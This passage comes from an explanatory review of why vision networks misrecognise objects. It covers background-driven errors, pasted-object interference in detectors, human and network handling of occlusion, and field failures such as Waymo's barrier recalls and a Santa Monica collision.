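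Both results can be correct, because software and people don't remove the same things. Ryali and colleagues caution that ImageNet-A is also difficult for the software that finds the main object. This software looks for whatever stands out most, which may be the wrong object in a cluttered picture. If it keeps the bench and deletes the lynx, no classifier can identify the lynx. The volunteers knew the label, so they could draw the box around the right animal.

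Removing the background also differs from cropping because it leaves an empty area that the network still has to process. Jain and colleagues found that black areas can push ResNet-50 toward labels such as "crossword puzzle". In another of Ryali and colleagues' tests, on ordinary photographs from nine broad classes, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 95.6% on the originals to 86.8% when the background was black. The missing background and the blackness itself may both contribute to that loss. In ImageNet-A, the same effects could cancel out some of the benefit of removing clutter.

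Hand cropping is therefore the better test of whether surroundings cause errors, and its results suggest that they cause a substantial share of the errors in ImageNet-A. The result from Ryali and colleagues mainly shows how hard it is to get the benefit of cropping automatically. Some of their self-supervised networks even became less accurate without the background. The researchers suggest that these networks relied too much on backgrounds, though poor separation of the object could have had the same effect.

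Clutter can't account for all the errors, because people still did much better than networks after most of it was gone. Li and colleagues made a second set of 3,286 photographs by trimming the surroundings until the object filled a typical share of the picture. They left out very small objects and those that ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping. EfficientNet-B7 scored 49.57% on the set. Two of four volunteers passed a qualifying test on ordinary photographs, and they scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 photographs from the set. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to variation in the objects themselves, including partial occlusion and unusual angles.

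### How often a background misleads

A collection of failures can't show how common a cause is in ordinary photographs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, addressed this with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as "bird", "vehicle" and "insect". For each photograph, they recorded a network's answer to three images:

- the original
- the background alone, with more background in place of the object
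- the object on a background taken at random from another photograph

A background counts as misleading here if the network classified the object correctly on a random background but misclassified both the original photograph and the background alone. This was the case for about 3% of one ResNet-50's predictions. The network misclassified about 14% of the original photographs, so misleading backgrounds account for roughly a fifth of its errors.

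Backgrounds helped the network much more often. For about 35% of the photographs, it recognized the object in the original but not on a random background. That figure probably overstates how much the network needed the original background, because cutting and pasting the object also causes some errors. When Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class, such as one bird's background behind another bird, the network's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8%. With random backgrounds, it fell to 53.6%. So the network lost about 12 of the 32 points even when the background still suggested the right class.

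Networks trained only on pictures with the objects removed could often classify the original photographs correctly from the background alone. They were about 40% to 50% accurate, compared with 11% for guessing.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background in their collection made the network assign the background's class. One background from an insect photograph made it label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

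This helps reconcile the 3% with the many failures in ImageNet-A. Misleading backgrounds are uncommon in a typical set of photographs, but a search through a large collection will find plenty of them. A fixed camera records the same background in every picture, so if that background suggests the wrong label, the error rate on its pictures could be far above the 3% average.

Among networks trained on all of ImageNet, replacing a background of the same class with a random one lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points, and the drop tended to be smaller in more accurate networks. These networks were also better at classifying images from the background alone. They had apparently learned more associations between objects and their surroundings, but relied more on the object when the two conflicted.

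All these results come from classifiers. A detector labels each object separately, so one might expect things elsewhere in the picture not to affect it.

### The elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how pasting an object into a photograph affects the detections around it. They first ran a version of Faster R-CNN that was among the most accurate detectors of the time on a photograph of a living room from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. It found objects such as a chair, a cup and a book. They then cut an elephant out of another photograph along its outline, pasted it into the room in many different positions, and ran the detector again for each one.

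The detector often missed the elephant, and in one position it labelled it "chair". The elephant also affected the detection of other objects. The detector stopped detecting the cup when the elephant was in some positions and the book when it was in others, and in one position the label of the real chair changed to "couch". Some of these changes involved objects that the elephant didn't overlap.

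To measure how often this happens, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of 5 pixels. For each position, they paired the new boxes with the original ones that had the same label, then computed a score:

match score = sum of the overlaps between paired boxes ÷ number of boxes

The number of boxes is either the count before pasting or the count after pasting minus one for the pasted object, whichever is larger. An overlap of 1 means the two boxes are identical. If the detector originally found five objects, then loses one and leaves the other four boxes unchanged, the score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The next table gives the percentage of positions that score below a loose threshold and below a strict one.

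| Positions counted | Below 0.5 | Below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any detected object | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no detected object | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the disruption came from positions where the pasted object covered something, but some occurred where it touched none of the detected objects. In the example with five objects, losing one would leave the score well above 0.5, so the loose threshold misses many changes. The strict threshold catches them, but it also counts slight shifts in the boxes. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 29 photographs and because the results caption describes the threshold differently, as the minimum overlap for a single pair of boxes.

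### How clutter can affect a distant detection

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the main cause is interference between features. A detector classifies a cup using features from a region around it, but the receptive fields of those features can extend far beyond that region. The elephant can therefore change the features at the cup's position without covering any of the cup's pixels. This effect should usually weaken with distance, but even a small change can matter if the cup's score was close to the threshold for reporting a detection.

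The shape of the region is a second source of interference. Detectors use rectangular regions, which few objects fill. The corners contain background or parts of neighbouring objects, and the detector combines features from the corners with those of the object.

Pixels that aren't part of an object can change the label a detector gives it, whether they lie inside or outside its bounding box. In one picture, YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Rosenfeld and colleagues blacked out everything outside the cat's box, and the label stayed the same. When they also blacked out everything inside the box that wasn't cat, the label changed to "cat", so the other pixels in the box had caused the error. They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog", so pixels outside the box could also affect the label. Because the experiment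 used a single picture, it shows that such interference can occur but not how often.

A third possible cause is non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate detections. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object, keeps the one with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Suppose box A fits a chair and has suppressed an overlapping box B labeled "couch". If the elephant lowers A's score enough for A to disappear, B is no longer suppressed and the detector reports a couch. B might then suppress a third box further away, and the effect could continue across the room.

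Non-maximum suppression can spread a change in the detections only after something else has altered a score or added a box. When the elephant covers none of the detected objects, interference through wide receptive fields is a plausible source of that first change.

Learned associations could also contribute. If elephants and books rarely appear together in the training photographs, the elephant's features may count as evidence against a book. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider this possible but think interference is the more basic cause.

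### Whether pasted objects are a fair test

The detector might be reacting to the editing. An elephant is unlikely to be in a living room, and a cut-out has abrupt edges that seldom occur in photographs.

Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects to new positions within the same photograph to avoid unlikely combinations, but detections still changed. When they put a copy of a cow near a television, the detector labelled the cow's foot "remote", and it labelled the base of a partly covered plant "handbag" or "cup" when a person's hand was nearby. Unfamiliar pairings of objects therefore can't fully explain the errors. These errors look like learned associations, since remote controls are often near televisions and people often hold cups.

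Copies within a photograph still have artificial edges, so this test doesn't resolve the other half of the objection. Xiao and colleagues measured a 12-point loss with backgrounds from the same class, which suggests that cutting and pasting can considerably harm performance, at least for classifiers.

However, artificial edges can't explain the central result, because they surround the elephant, while the cup and the pixels next to it are unchanged. If the model no longer detects the cup, information from elsewhere in the picture must have affected its decision. The objection is stronger when applied to the size of the effect, because real objects without cut-out edges might disrupt distant detections less than 4.5% of the time.

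The detectors in the experiment were CNNs from 2018 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. In detectors built on vision transformers, the elephant can interfere with detection of the cup even more directly, because attention can connect the two in the first layer, though training might teach these detectors to give the elephant little weight. Researchers could test for such interference without pasting by photographing a room from a fixed position with and without a real object, then comparing the detections of everything else.

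## How do people recognise an object they see only in part?

Amodal completion, or seeing a partly covered object as whole, usually takes no effort. Someone looking at a dog behind a picket fence sees one dog, not several slices of dog, as Scientific American's *Reading between the Lines* describes it. People don't seem to see the hidden parts, whereas in illusory figures they seem to see a surface that isn't there. Kellman, Yin and Shipley (1998) point out that people can say whether such an illusory surface has a small blue spot on it. They can't say this about the part of the dog behind a slat, although they assume that part exists.

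### Letters behind an ink blot

In 1981, the psychologist Albert Bregman published a demonstration that a visible occluder can help people recognise what it partly hides. It shows several letters with irregular pieces missing. The fragments are hard to identify on a blank page, but people see the letters immediately when an ink blot fills the missing areas, although the visible pieces of the letters are the same in both pictures. Ekroll (2017), who presents a version with the letter B, adds that people have a strong feeling that the hidden parts are there, even though there may be nothing behind the blot.

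The usual explanation involves border ownership, meaning which of two adjoining surfaces an edge belongs to. Without the blot, the cut end of a fragment looks like its real end, so each fragment appears to be a small, complete and unfamiliar shape. With the blot, the same edge belongs to the blot, so the letter can continue underneath and join another fragment.

Some cells in the visual cortex respond differently to an edge depending on which side of it the object is on. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that these cells need information from outside their usual receptive fields, and that this signal comes later than the first response to the edge. Both facts suggest that recurrent processing is involved.

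People also recognise pictured objects better when they can see what is covering them. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) found that people recognised objects behind a black surface more accurately than objects with parts missing and nothing in front of them.

For networks, a visible occluder often does harm instead, as when black patches led ResNet-50 to answer "crossword puzzle".

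### Searching for a notched square

In 1998, Rensink and Enns tested whether people complete shapes automatically or work out what must be hidden, a question Bregman's demonstration leaves open. They used visual search, in which people look for one item among many. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, includes a version in which the target is a square with a notch and the other squares are complete. People find the target easily when the notch is empty, but when a disk sits in the notch, the target looks like a complete square behind a disk and is much harder to find.

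People would find the target more easily if they saw only the visible fragment, but they complete the square anyway, which is good evidence that completion is automatic. Rensink and Enns also found the reverse effect, in which a fragment that was hard to find became easy to find once its completed shape differed from everything around it. They conclude that early vision removes the edges that belong to the occluder and links the regions on either side, which fits the border-ownership account of Bregman's letters.

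Researchers can test whether a network completes partly hidden shapes by comparing its internal responses to different images, even though it doesn't search a display. If it does complete them, its response to a square behind a disk should be closer to its response to a complete square than to its response to a notched square. *MindSet* cites an earlier study in which VGG-16 showed no sign of completing shapes.

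Other networks have done better with simple shapes. *What do we see behind an occluder?* inferred from people's search times that they perceived the hidden part of an object as continuing the overall pattern of the visible part. Networks trained to categorise objects gave similar results for simple shapes but not for complex ones.

A person or network can also recognise an object without completing its hidden shape. Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) distinguish completion from recognition by the visible parts, as when a mane is enough to identify a lion. People do both, though Baker and colleagues consider completion more basic and obligatory. A network that relies only on visible parts could fail every completion test and still label most partly covered objects correctly.

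### Later responses in the brain

The brain takes longer to recognise an object that is partly hidden. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (Kang, Midler and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which responses specific to an object emerged about 50 to 100 milliseconds later when part of the object was hidden.

Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, measured this delay with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Fifteen people saw pictures of a camel, a deer, a car and a motorcycle for 34 milliseconds each. Black circles covered 0%, 60% or 80% of the object. The pictures of uncovered objects also contained circles, so the presence of circles alone couldn't explain a difference.

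For each millisecond, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish between the two objects in a pair, using the signals from 306 sensors. If the classifier succeeded, the two objects must have produced different brain activity at that moment.

| | Uncovered | 60% covered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier first beats chance | 79 ms | 123 ms | 44 ms |
| Classifier is most accurate | 139 ms | 199 ms | 60 ms |

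At 80% cover, the classifier never reliably beat chance, although people could still categorise the objects more accurately than chance. The recordings evidently do not capture all the information that the brain uses.

A first sweep of signals can reach higher visual areas in about 100 milliseconds. The results for uncovered objects fit such a sweep, and the extra time for covered ones would allow recurrent processing. But a weak signal also takes longer to detect, even if it travels in only one direction. Rajaei and colleagues checked this explanation by training the classifier on uncovered objects and testing it on covered ones, then swapping the two sets. If covering an object only weakened the signal, the classifier should have done better in one of these tests than in the other. It did about equally well in both, and similar patterns of activity appeared later for covered objects. The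 delay therefore seems to be real, though it doesn't show what the brain does in the extra time.

### Interrupting recognition with a second image

In backward masking, a second image, such as a noise pattern, appears soon after the first. By then, the first sweep of signals has largely passed through the visual system, so many researchers think the mask mainly disrupts recurrent processing.

Tang and colleagues showed 21 people pictures of 325 objects from five categories (animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles). In most pictures, only randomly chosen parts of the object were visible. Each picture appeared for between 25 and 150 milliseconds, and then a grey screen or a noise pattern replaced it.

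With the grey screen, people were 80% accurate when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% accurate when about 10% was. Guessing would give 20%. The noise pattern greatly reduced accuracy on these partial objects if it appeared within 100 milliseconds. For whole objects, it made a difference only at the shortest presentation times. The noise pattern had similar effects on objects behind a black occluder and on novel shapes, so the difficulty was not limited to familiar objects or to pictures with deleted parts.

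The difference between whole and partial objects may be smaller than it appears from the scores. People named whole objects almost perfectly without a mask, so the mask could have removed some information without lowering their accuracy.

Tang and colleagues also compared the effect of masking with earlier brain recordings from electrodes inside the heads of patients with epilepsy. In one example, the response to a whole object peaked before 200 milliseconds, while responses to four partial views of the same object peaked between 206 and 248 milliseconds. Another 33 people then viewed the partial images with masks. Masking tended to impair recognition more for images that had produced later responses, but the correlation was 0.37, so the delay accounts for about 14% of the variation between images. A weak relationship is expected because the delays came from single trials and different people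 took part in the two experiments.

Rajaei and colleagues found an even sharper contrast, in which a mask that began 17 milliseconds after the picture ended reduced accuracy on covered objects but had no significant effect on uncovered ones. The mask also reduced the MEG classifier's accuracy on covered objects between 185 and 237 milliseconds, around the time of the late peak.

Masking might also work without recurrence. In an older theory, signals from the mask travel along a fast pathway and overtake slower signals from the object. Rajaei and colleagues reject a purely feedforward account because masking did not impair recognition of uncovered objects. But a covered object may produce a weaker or slower response that is easier to disrupt, even in a feedforward system. So masking and delayed responses are strong evidence that covered objects need more processing time, but weaker evidence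 that the brain uses this time for recurrent processing. Kang and colleagues make the same distinction.

### Explaining away the missing parts

Recurrence could help by using information about the occluder to interpret what lies behind it. Suppose an animal is either a cat or a rabbit, and the two are equally common. Its ear shape is four times as likely for a cat, but no long tail is visible. If 90% of photographs of uncovered cats show the tail and no rabbit has a long one, a missing tail is ten times as likely for a rabbit. The odds of a cat are then 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29%.

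If a post covers the place where the tail would be, no tail would be visible on either animal. Recognising the post therefore "explains away" the missing tail, which is no longer evidence against a cat, and the odds return to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Kang and colleagues looked for this kind of computation in 23 network designs. They made small greyscale pictures in which one item (a T-shirt, pullover, bag or ankle boot) hid 50% to 75% of another. In the main task, the networks had to name both items. Most of the recurrent networks named the front item first and the hidden one at the next step. In a control task, the networks named only the hidden item.

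Nearly all these recurrent networks recognised the hidden item more accurately when they also had to name the item in front. Naming the hidden item first didn't help them recognise the front one, which had no missing parts to account for, so the improvement probably didn't come simply from training with two items to name.

The researchers then interfered with the networks directly, replacing a network's internal state after the first step with that of a copy that had been shown the same hidden item behind a different front item. The network became significantly worse at recognising the hidden item, while the corresponding change had little effect on recognition of the front item. The network must therefore have been using information about the front item at the second step. Recognition of the hidden item suffered most when they replaced the state of the lower layers, which process simpler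 features.

The benefit also appeared in CORnet-R, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system. Kang and colleagues trained it on computer-generated rooms containing objects from ten classes. The network recognised the hidden object more accurately when it classified the occluder first than when it classified the hidden object first.

These networks were given labels for the occluders, and their task required them to identify the occluder before the hidden object. Kang and colleagues stress that explaining-away depended on this order. Standard ImageNet training doesn't require a network to identify a fence before the bird behind it, so adding recurrent connections to a network trained this way would not necessarily produce explaining-away.

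Kang and colleagues looked for the effect in people by briefly showing participants a single object, followed by a picture of one object partly covering another, and asking them to name the covered object. Participants were 76.5% accurate when the first picture had shown the occluder and 72.5% accurate when it had shown a random object. They also responded faster after seeing the occluder, taking 0.935 seconds rather than 0.974.

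People who first saw the occluder had an advantage over those who first saw a random object, of 4.4 points at the lowest levels of cover and 3.0 at the highest. Ordinary priming, in which seeing something makes it easier to recognise again, should help people recognise the occluder rather than the object behind it. But every trial began with a picture of some object, so the random object may have distracted people instead of the occluder helping them. Trials without a first picture would distinguish between these possibilities. Only 41 of the 182 participants passed the quality checks, which is another reason to repeat the experiment.

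### Adding recurrence to a network

Tang and colleagues added recurrence to AlexNet by connecting all 4,096 units in one of its last layers to one another. They calculated the connection weights from pictures of whole objects, so that the layer's response to each whole object became a stable state, called an attractor. A partial object puts the layer in a different state, and repeated updates move the layer towards an attractor.

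Recurrence significantly raised AlexNet's accuracy on partial objects, to 57%. The gains levelled off after about 10 to 20 updates. When the researchers fed a noise mask into the network after two updates, its accuracy was 37%, compared with 58% when they waited for 256 updates. Masking has a similar effect on people.

Neither version of AlexNet was trained on partial objects, because Tang and colleagues wanted to test whether a network could generalise from whole ones. The result therefore can't show how well a feedforward network, which has no recurrent connections, would do if it were trained on partial objects. The recurrent version also had an attractor for each whole object, which may have given it an advantage.

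Spoerer and colleagues trained feedforward and recurrent networks to recognise computer-generated digits in the same occluded images. The digits were either behind scattered fragments of other digits or in a pile where the network had to name every digit. *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* (Ernst, Burwick and Triesch, 2021) extended this work to handwritten digits, clothing and 79 household objects, with two other items in front of each target.

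Recurrent connections add weights, and the extra weights alone could improve accuracy. Both teams therefore included feedforward networks with larger filters, which have more weights and cover more of the image. Ernst and colleagues also tested a feedforward network with four layers instead of two. The next table gives error rates. The recurrent network has connections within layers and from the second layer back to the first.

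| Test | Two layers, larger filters | Four layers | Two layers, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, light debris | 1.7% | not tested | 0.8% |
| Digits, heavy debris | 29.6% | not tested | 9.3% |
| Five overlapping digits | 14.0% | not tested | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits, varied positions | 42.9% | 33.8% | 24.5% |
| Clothing, varied positions | 51.4% | 40.8% | 35.2% |
| Household objects, centred | 28.4% | 19.9% | 21.2% |

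The first three rows come from Spoerer and colleagues and the others from Ernst and colleagues, using images from a single viewpoint.

Recurrence helped most with heavy debris, where it cut the error rate by about two-thirds. The debris caused the feedforward network's errors, since the same trained network misread only 0.3% of unobstructed digits. But the advantage of recurrence isn't specific to occlusion, because it also cut the error rate on handwritten digits covered in heavy random noise from 17.4% to 8.9%. Spoerer and colleagues had expected no particular benefit there.

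Ernst and colleagues examined how the recurrent networks' answers changed over four steps. In the examples they analysed, the later steps reinforced a correct first answer in roughly 80% of cases and revised the answer in about 20%. One network first classified a partly covered "2" as a "5", then changed its answer to "2". Maps of the image areas that influenced the answer became more concentrated on the target and less on the occluders. The networks' internal response to a covered digit also became more similar to their response to an uncovered one. These changes are consistent with the networks gradually discounting the occluder, but other forms of refinement could also produce them.

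The four-layer network did slightly better than the recurrent one on household objects, the most realistic items in the table, which weakens the case for recurrence. But the household objects were always in the centre of the image, and this may matter more than their realism, because the four-layer network also did better on centred handwritten digits (16.0% error compared with 17.3%) and centred clothing (21.4% compared with 23.4%). Testing household objects in varied positions would help settle this.

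Results from such small networks are a weak guide to modern vision systems. Both teams used images of 32 by 32 pixels. The fully recurrent network for digits had about 38,000 weights, whereas AlexNet has about 60 million. The experiments show that recurrence can improve a two-layer network, but most networks in use have many more layers.

### More layers instead of recurrence

A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a deeper feedforward network in which several layers share the same weights. It stores fewer weights than an ordinary feedforward network of the same depth, but still does the calculations at every step. It can also run for more steps on a difficult image, whereas an ordinary feedforward network has a fixed number of layers.

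Rajaei and colleagues relied on this equivalence when they treated a 152-layer ResNet as a five-layer network with recurrent connections. The model matched human accuracy after 13 recurrent stages when 60% of the object was hidden, and after 43 when 80% was. AlexNet, which has eight layers, did much worse on partly hidden objects. Because the better model is also a very deep feedforward network, the comparison can't separate the benefit of recurrence from that of depth. Rajaei and colleagues acknowledge that the number of processing steps is probably the main difference between the models.

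Kang and colleagues tested depth more directly by training a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers on the clothing pictures. It did nearly as well as the best recurrent network and better than most of the others. Across their designs, accuracy depended much more on the number of successive processing steps than on the number of weights, though the benefit of adding steps levelled off after about eight. But among networks with similar numbers of weights, the recurrent ones were far more accurate.

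Explaining away an occluder doesn't require recurrence. Kang and colleagues built feedforward networks that identified the occluder at an intermediate layer and the hidden item at a later one. These networks recognised the hidden item better than networks that identified the two in the opposite order, because they had information about the occluder first.

Training on more data may be another way to recognise partly hidden objects, since the networks that outscored people in the test by Tousi and colleagues had learned from very large datasets. But a network can match people's accuracy without using the same process. A feedforward network may learn from millions of examples to do what the brain does with fewer stages and additional time.

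Adding recurrence does not guarantee completion either. *Amodal Completion of Occluded Objects in Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, used four psychological tasks to test a visual search model built on VGG16. Neither the standard feedforward model nor a fine-tuned version with a recurrent layer completed occluded objects automatically. The study suggests that networks need better ways to extract and combine an object's overall structure. It tested only one family of models, so a network with recurrence throughout its layers, or with training that rewards completion, might do better.

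Recurrence is one possible way to recognise partly covered objects. The experiments on people are better evidence that the brain uses it than that artificial networks need it.

### Glimpses through moving gaps

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to rely on a single still view. Suppose a dog stands directly behind a fence with slats 9 centimetres wide and gaps of 3 centimetres. A single photograph would show only about a quarter of the dog. But if the dog walks 9 centimetres, every part of its side will pass a gap at least once, and someone who can remember the glimpses and line them up will have seen the whole side.

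Psychologists have found that people can often recognise a figure passing behind a narrow slit, even though they see only a thin slice of it at a time. People also perceive an object as continuing to exist when it disappears behind something. *A Further Note on Occlusion* connects this with amodal completion, in which a surface seems to extend behind an occluder. An object similarly seems to have existed before it came into view. This perceived persistence lets people treat successive glimpses as views of one object.

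Movement by the observer also helps, because nearby things shift more in the image than distant ones. Two eyes provide a similar difference in viewpoint without movement. In Ernst and colleagues' images, the target was 50 centimetres away, the nearest edge of one occluder was 40 centimetres away, and the two viewpoints were 6.8 centimetres apart. The edge therefore crosses the target at places 1.7 centimetres apart (6.8 × 10 ÷ 40), so each eye can see a strip that the other cannot. Moving one eye sideways by 6.8 centimetres would reveal the same strips one after the other.

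On household objects, adding a second viewpoint reduced the recurrent network's error rate from 21.2% to 6.9%, and the four-layer feedforward network's from 19.9% to 6.4%. Switching between the two designs made much less difference. Some of the improvement may come from a cue in the images, because the target was always in the same place in both views while the occluders shifted. A network could learn to detect whatever stayed still. People have a similar cue when both eyes point at the target, but two ordinary cameras would not necessarily provide it.

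Most benchmarks leave out these sources of information. Kassaw and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Tousi and colleagues all tested people and models on single still images. The comparison is fair because people and models see the same evidence, but the scores probably underestimate how well people recognise a moving animal behind a fence. Showing people and models the same clips, both as single frames and in motion, would measure how much each gains from the extra views.

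## What is known about these errors in systems in use?

Car and security cameras record video, so they capture some of the extra views that single-image benchmarks lack. But they have to recognize objects in glare, rain and darkness, often from far away.

The evidence about errors in systems in use varies in quality. Field measurements compare a model's answers with the known answers for images of real scenes, which gives an error rate under real occlusion. Official records, such as recall reports and regulators' investigations, show that a particular failure happened, but seldom how often it happens or which part of the system caused it. Anecdotes can only show that an error is possible.

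Field measurements rarely isolate the effect of occlusion. If a system misses a pedestrian behind a hedge at dusk, the cause may be the hedge, the distance, the dim light or motion blur, and nobody has a picture of the same pedestrian at the same moment without the hedge for comparison.

### Tree trunks in Quebec

Machines that harvest or count trees have to find trunks through leaves and branches. Duclos, Guimont-Martin and colleagues (2025) photographed natural forests in Quebec for *SilvaScenes* and outlined 1,421 trunks of 28 species in 164 images. Forestry experts identified most of the trees on the spot, using leaves and cones as well as bark. The researchers estimated by eye how much of each trunk was covered, and found that nearly half were at least 25% covered and almost one in seven at least 75%.

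The best of the trained networks was Mask2Former, a 2022 design for outlining objects, built here on a large Swin transformer. Its average recall was 28.5 points lower for trunks that were at least 75% covered than for trunks less than 25% covered. The drop was 33.8 points when the network also had to name the species. Average recall is the share of real trunks that the model outlined accurately enough, averaged over ten thresholds of intersection over union from 50% to 95%.

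Much of the loss for trunks probably came from badly fitting outlines rather than missed trees. At the loosest threshold, the model found 98.1% of all trunks. Even if every trunk it missed was in the most covered group, it would still have found about 86% of that group. These figures allow up to 100 guesses per image, including some with low confidence, so a system that ignored those would find fewer trunks. Outlines are hard to draw under heavy cover because the annotators continued each trunk behind leaves and branches wherever they could infer its shape, and the model had to do the same.

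Average precision, which also falls when the model reports trunks that don't exist, dropped from 80.6% to 24.1% for trunks and from 44.2% to 7.7% for species. The heavy-cover scores may be too low. A false detection matches no real trunk, so it has no occlusion level. If the scoring counted every false detection against every occlusion group, it would have penalised small groups the most.

Some of the loss of accuracy in naming species was probably unavoidable, because leaves hide the bark, which is the main evidence in photographs taken at ground level. Duclos and colleagues note that people also find it hard to identify species from images. They didn't test people on the covered trunks, so it's unclear how much better a model could have done.

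Trunk size could also explain part of the difference between the occlusion groups. The researchers did not match the groups for trunk width, and reducing the images from 1.6 to 0.1 megapixels lowered both average precision and average recall for trunks by about 20 points. The photographs came from a hand-held camera, which let the researchers limit blur, so recognition might be worse with a camera on a moving harvester.

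### Animals behind vegetation

Wildlife cameras also operate among foliage, but their errors are harder to attribute. Many take a picture when a heat sensor registers movement, and sun-warmed grass or branches moving in the wind can trigger them. The resulting empty photograph is a false alarm by the sensor, and becomes a recognition error only if a model then detects an animal in it.

Occlusion can raise the share of a wildlife detector's reports that are false, even if the detector mistakes branches for animals no more often. As an invented example, suppose a camera takes 1,000 photographs, 100 of which contain an animal, and the detector finds 90 of the animals. It also reports an animal in 2% of the 900 empty photographs, or 18 of them, so one in six of its reports is false. If summer growth hides more of the animals and the detector finds only 50, about one in four of its reports is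 false.

An overall error rate for such a camera therefore doesn't show how much the vegetation contributes to the errors. To measure that, someone would have to record how much of each animal is covered and score the empty photographs separately. The results for tree trunks are a poor substitute, because animals move and many have coats that blend into the undergrowth.

### Chains and gates across the road

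In May 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because some of them had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's report to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

A chain across a road is a thin foreground object that is itself the target, unlike a screen that hides a bird. Nearly all the pixels around the chain belong to the road beyond. If a camera has 40 pixels per degree of view, a chain 2 centimetres thick is about 5 pixels thick at 10 metres and between 1 and 2 pixels thick at 30 metres.

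It's unclear whether the cars failed to detect the chains. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected the objects or how it responded to the detection, without saying how many collisions involved each. It left the field for the cause unanswered. The record therefore doesn't show whether the fault lay in perception, which works out what is around the car, or planning, which decides how to drive.

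NHTSA wrote in a 2024 letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-2*, that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". This is evidence against poor visibility as a general explanation for the collisions. But the investigation also covered collisions with parked vehicles, so the phrase may not refer to the chains.

Waymo reported that a software release of 7 November 2024 made these collisions much less likely, but gave no rates. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still rolling out the release, so the car involved may not have had it yet.

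NHTSA closed its investigation of Waymo in July 2025, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025). By then, the regulator had found 367 reports of all kinds, including 109 crashes, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. These totals don't show how many cases involved thin barriers or how many involved a failure to detect one.

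Three other Waymo recalls also involve both detection and response, in different ways. They concern utility poles (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024)), flooded lanes (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)) and freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

| Recall | What happened in detection | What happened in response |
|---|---|---|
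| Utility poles, June 2024 | The software gave the pole a low "damage score" | The car could hit the pole if it lay in its path and the map had no hard road edge there |
| Chains and gates, May 2025 | Possibly at fault | Possibly at fault |
| Flooded lanes, May 2026 | The car detected water that might be too deep | It slowed but might not stop |
| Construction zones, July 2026 | The car may have failed to recognise the zone | It may have given priority to avoiding other hazards |

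None of the four defects, as Waymo describes them, involves an object partly hidden behind something else. They are evidence that driverless cars can mishandle objects in view, and that a collision alone doesn't prove there was a recognition error.

### Road users who were completely hidden

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

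The car could not recognise the child while the SUV hid them completely. It could only predict that a child might be there and slow down in advance. NHTSA therefore opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), one of its cars detected a child as soon as the child began to come into view, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child. Waymo's own model predicts that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

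These figures also show why the car's speed before the child appeared matters. Braking equally hard over the same distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, here about 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started at less than the square root of 253, or about 16 miles per hour, would have stopped within that distance. The calculation is rough because Waymo's speeds are approximate and the child was also moving, but it shows that a small reduction in speed can matter more than faster recognition.

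An earlier collision with a cyclist is harder to classify. In a statement quoted by The Robot Report, Waymo said that a truck had hidden the cyclist, who was following closely behind it, and that the car braked hard once the cyclist became "fully visible". Part of the cyclist may have been visible earlier, in which case a system better at recognising partly covered people might have braked sooner.

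### What lidar and radar add

Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the collisions with chains happened despite the extra sensors. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the time each one takes to return. This can separate an object from the mesh or foliage in front of it when a camera image mixes them together. For example, some pulses bounce off leaves 5 metres away, while others pass through the gaps and bounce off a person at 8 metres. The system can then use distance to tell the person from the leaves, even if the person's clothes are the same colour.

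Lidar can't penetrate leaves, so it records fewer points from a person behind them. A pulse partly blocked by a wire can also produce a misleading distance. Lidar may miss thin objects altogether. If its scan lines are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them is 3.5 centimetres at 10 metres and about 17 centimetres at 50 metres, so a distant horizontal chain could lie between two lines.

Knowing an object's position is not enough to identify it. Duclos and colleagues cite recent comparisons in which camera-based methods outlined trunks at ground level better than lidar-based ones. They take this as a hint that appearance matters more than geometry for this task. Lidar methods can identify tree species well from many combined scans, but a machine in a forest usually has a sparser view from one position.

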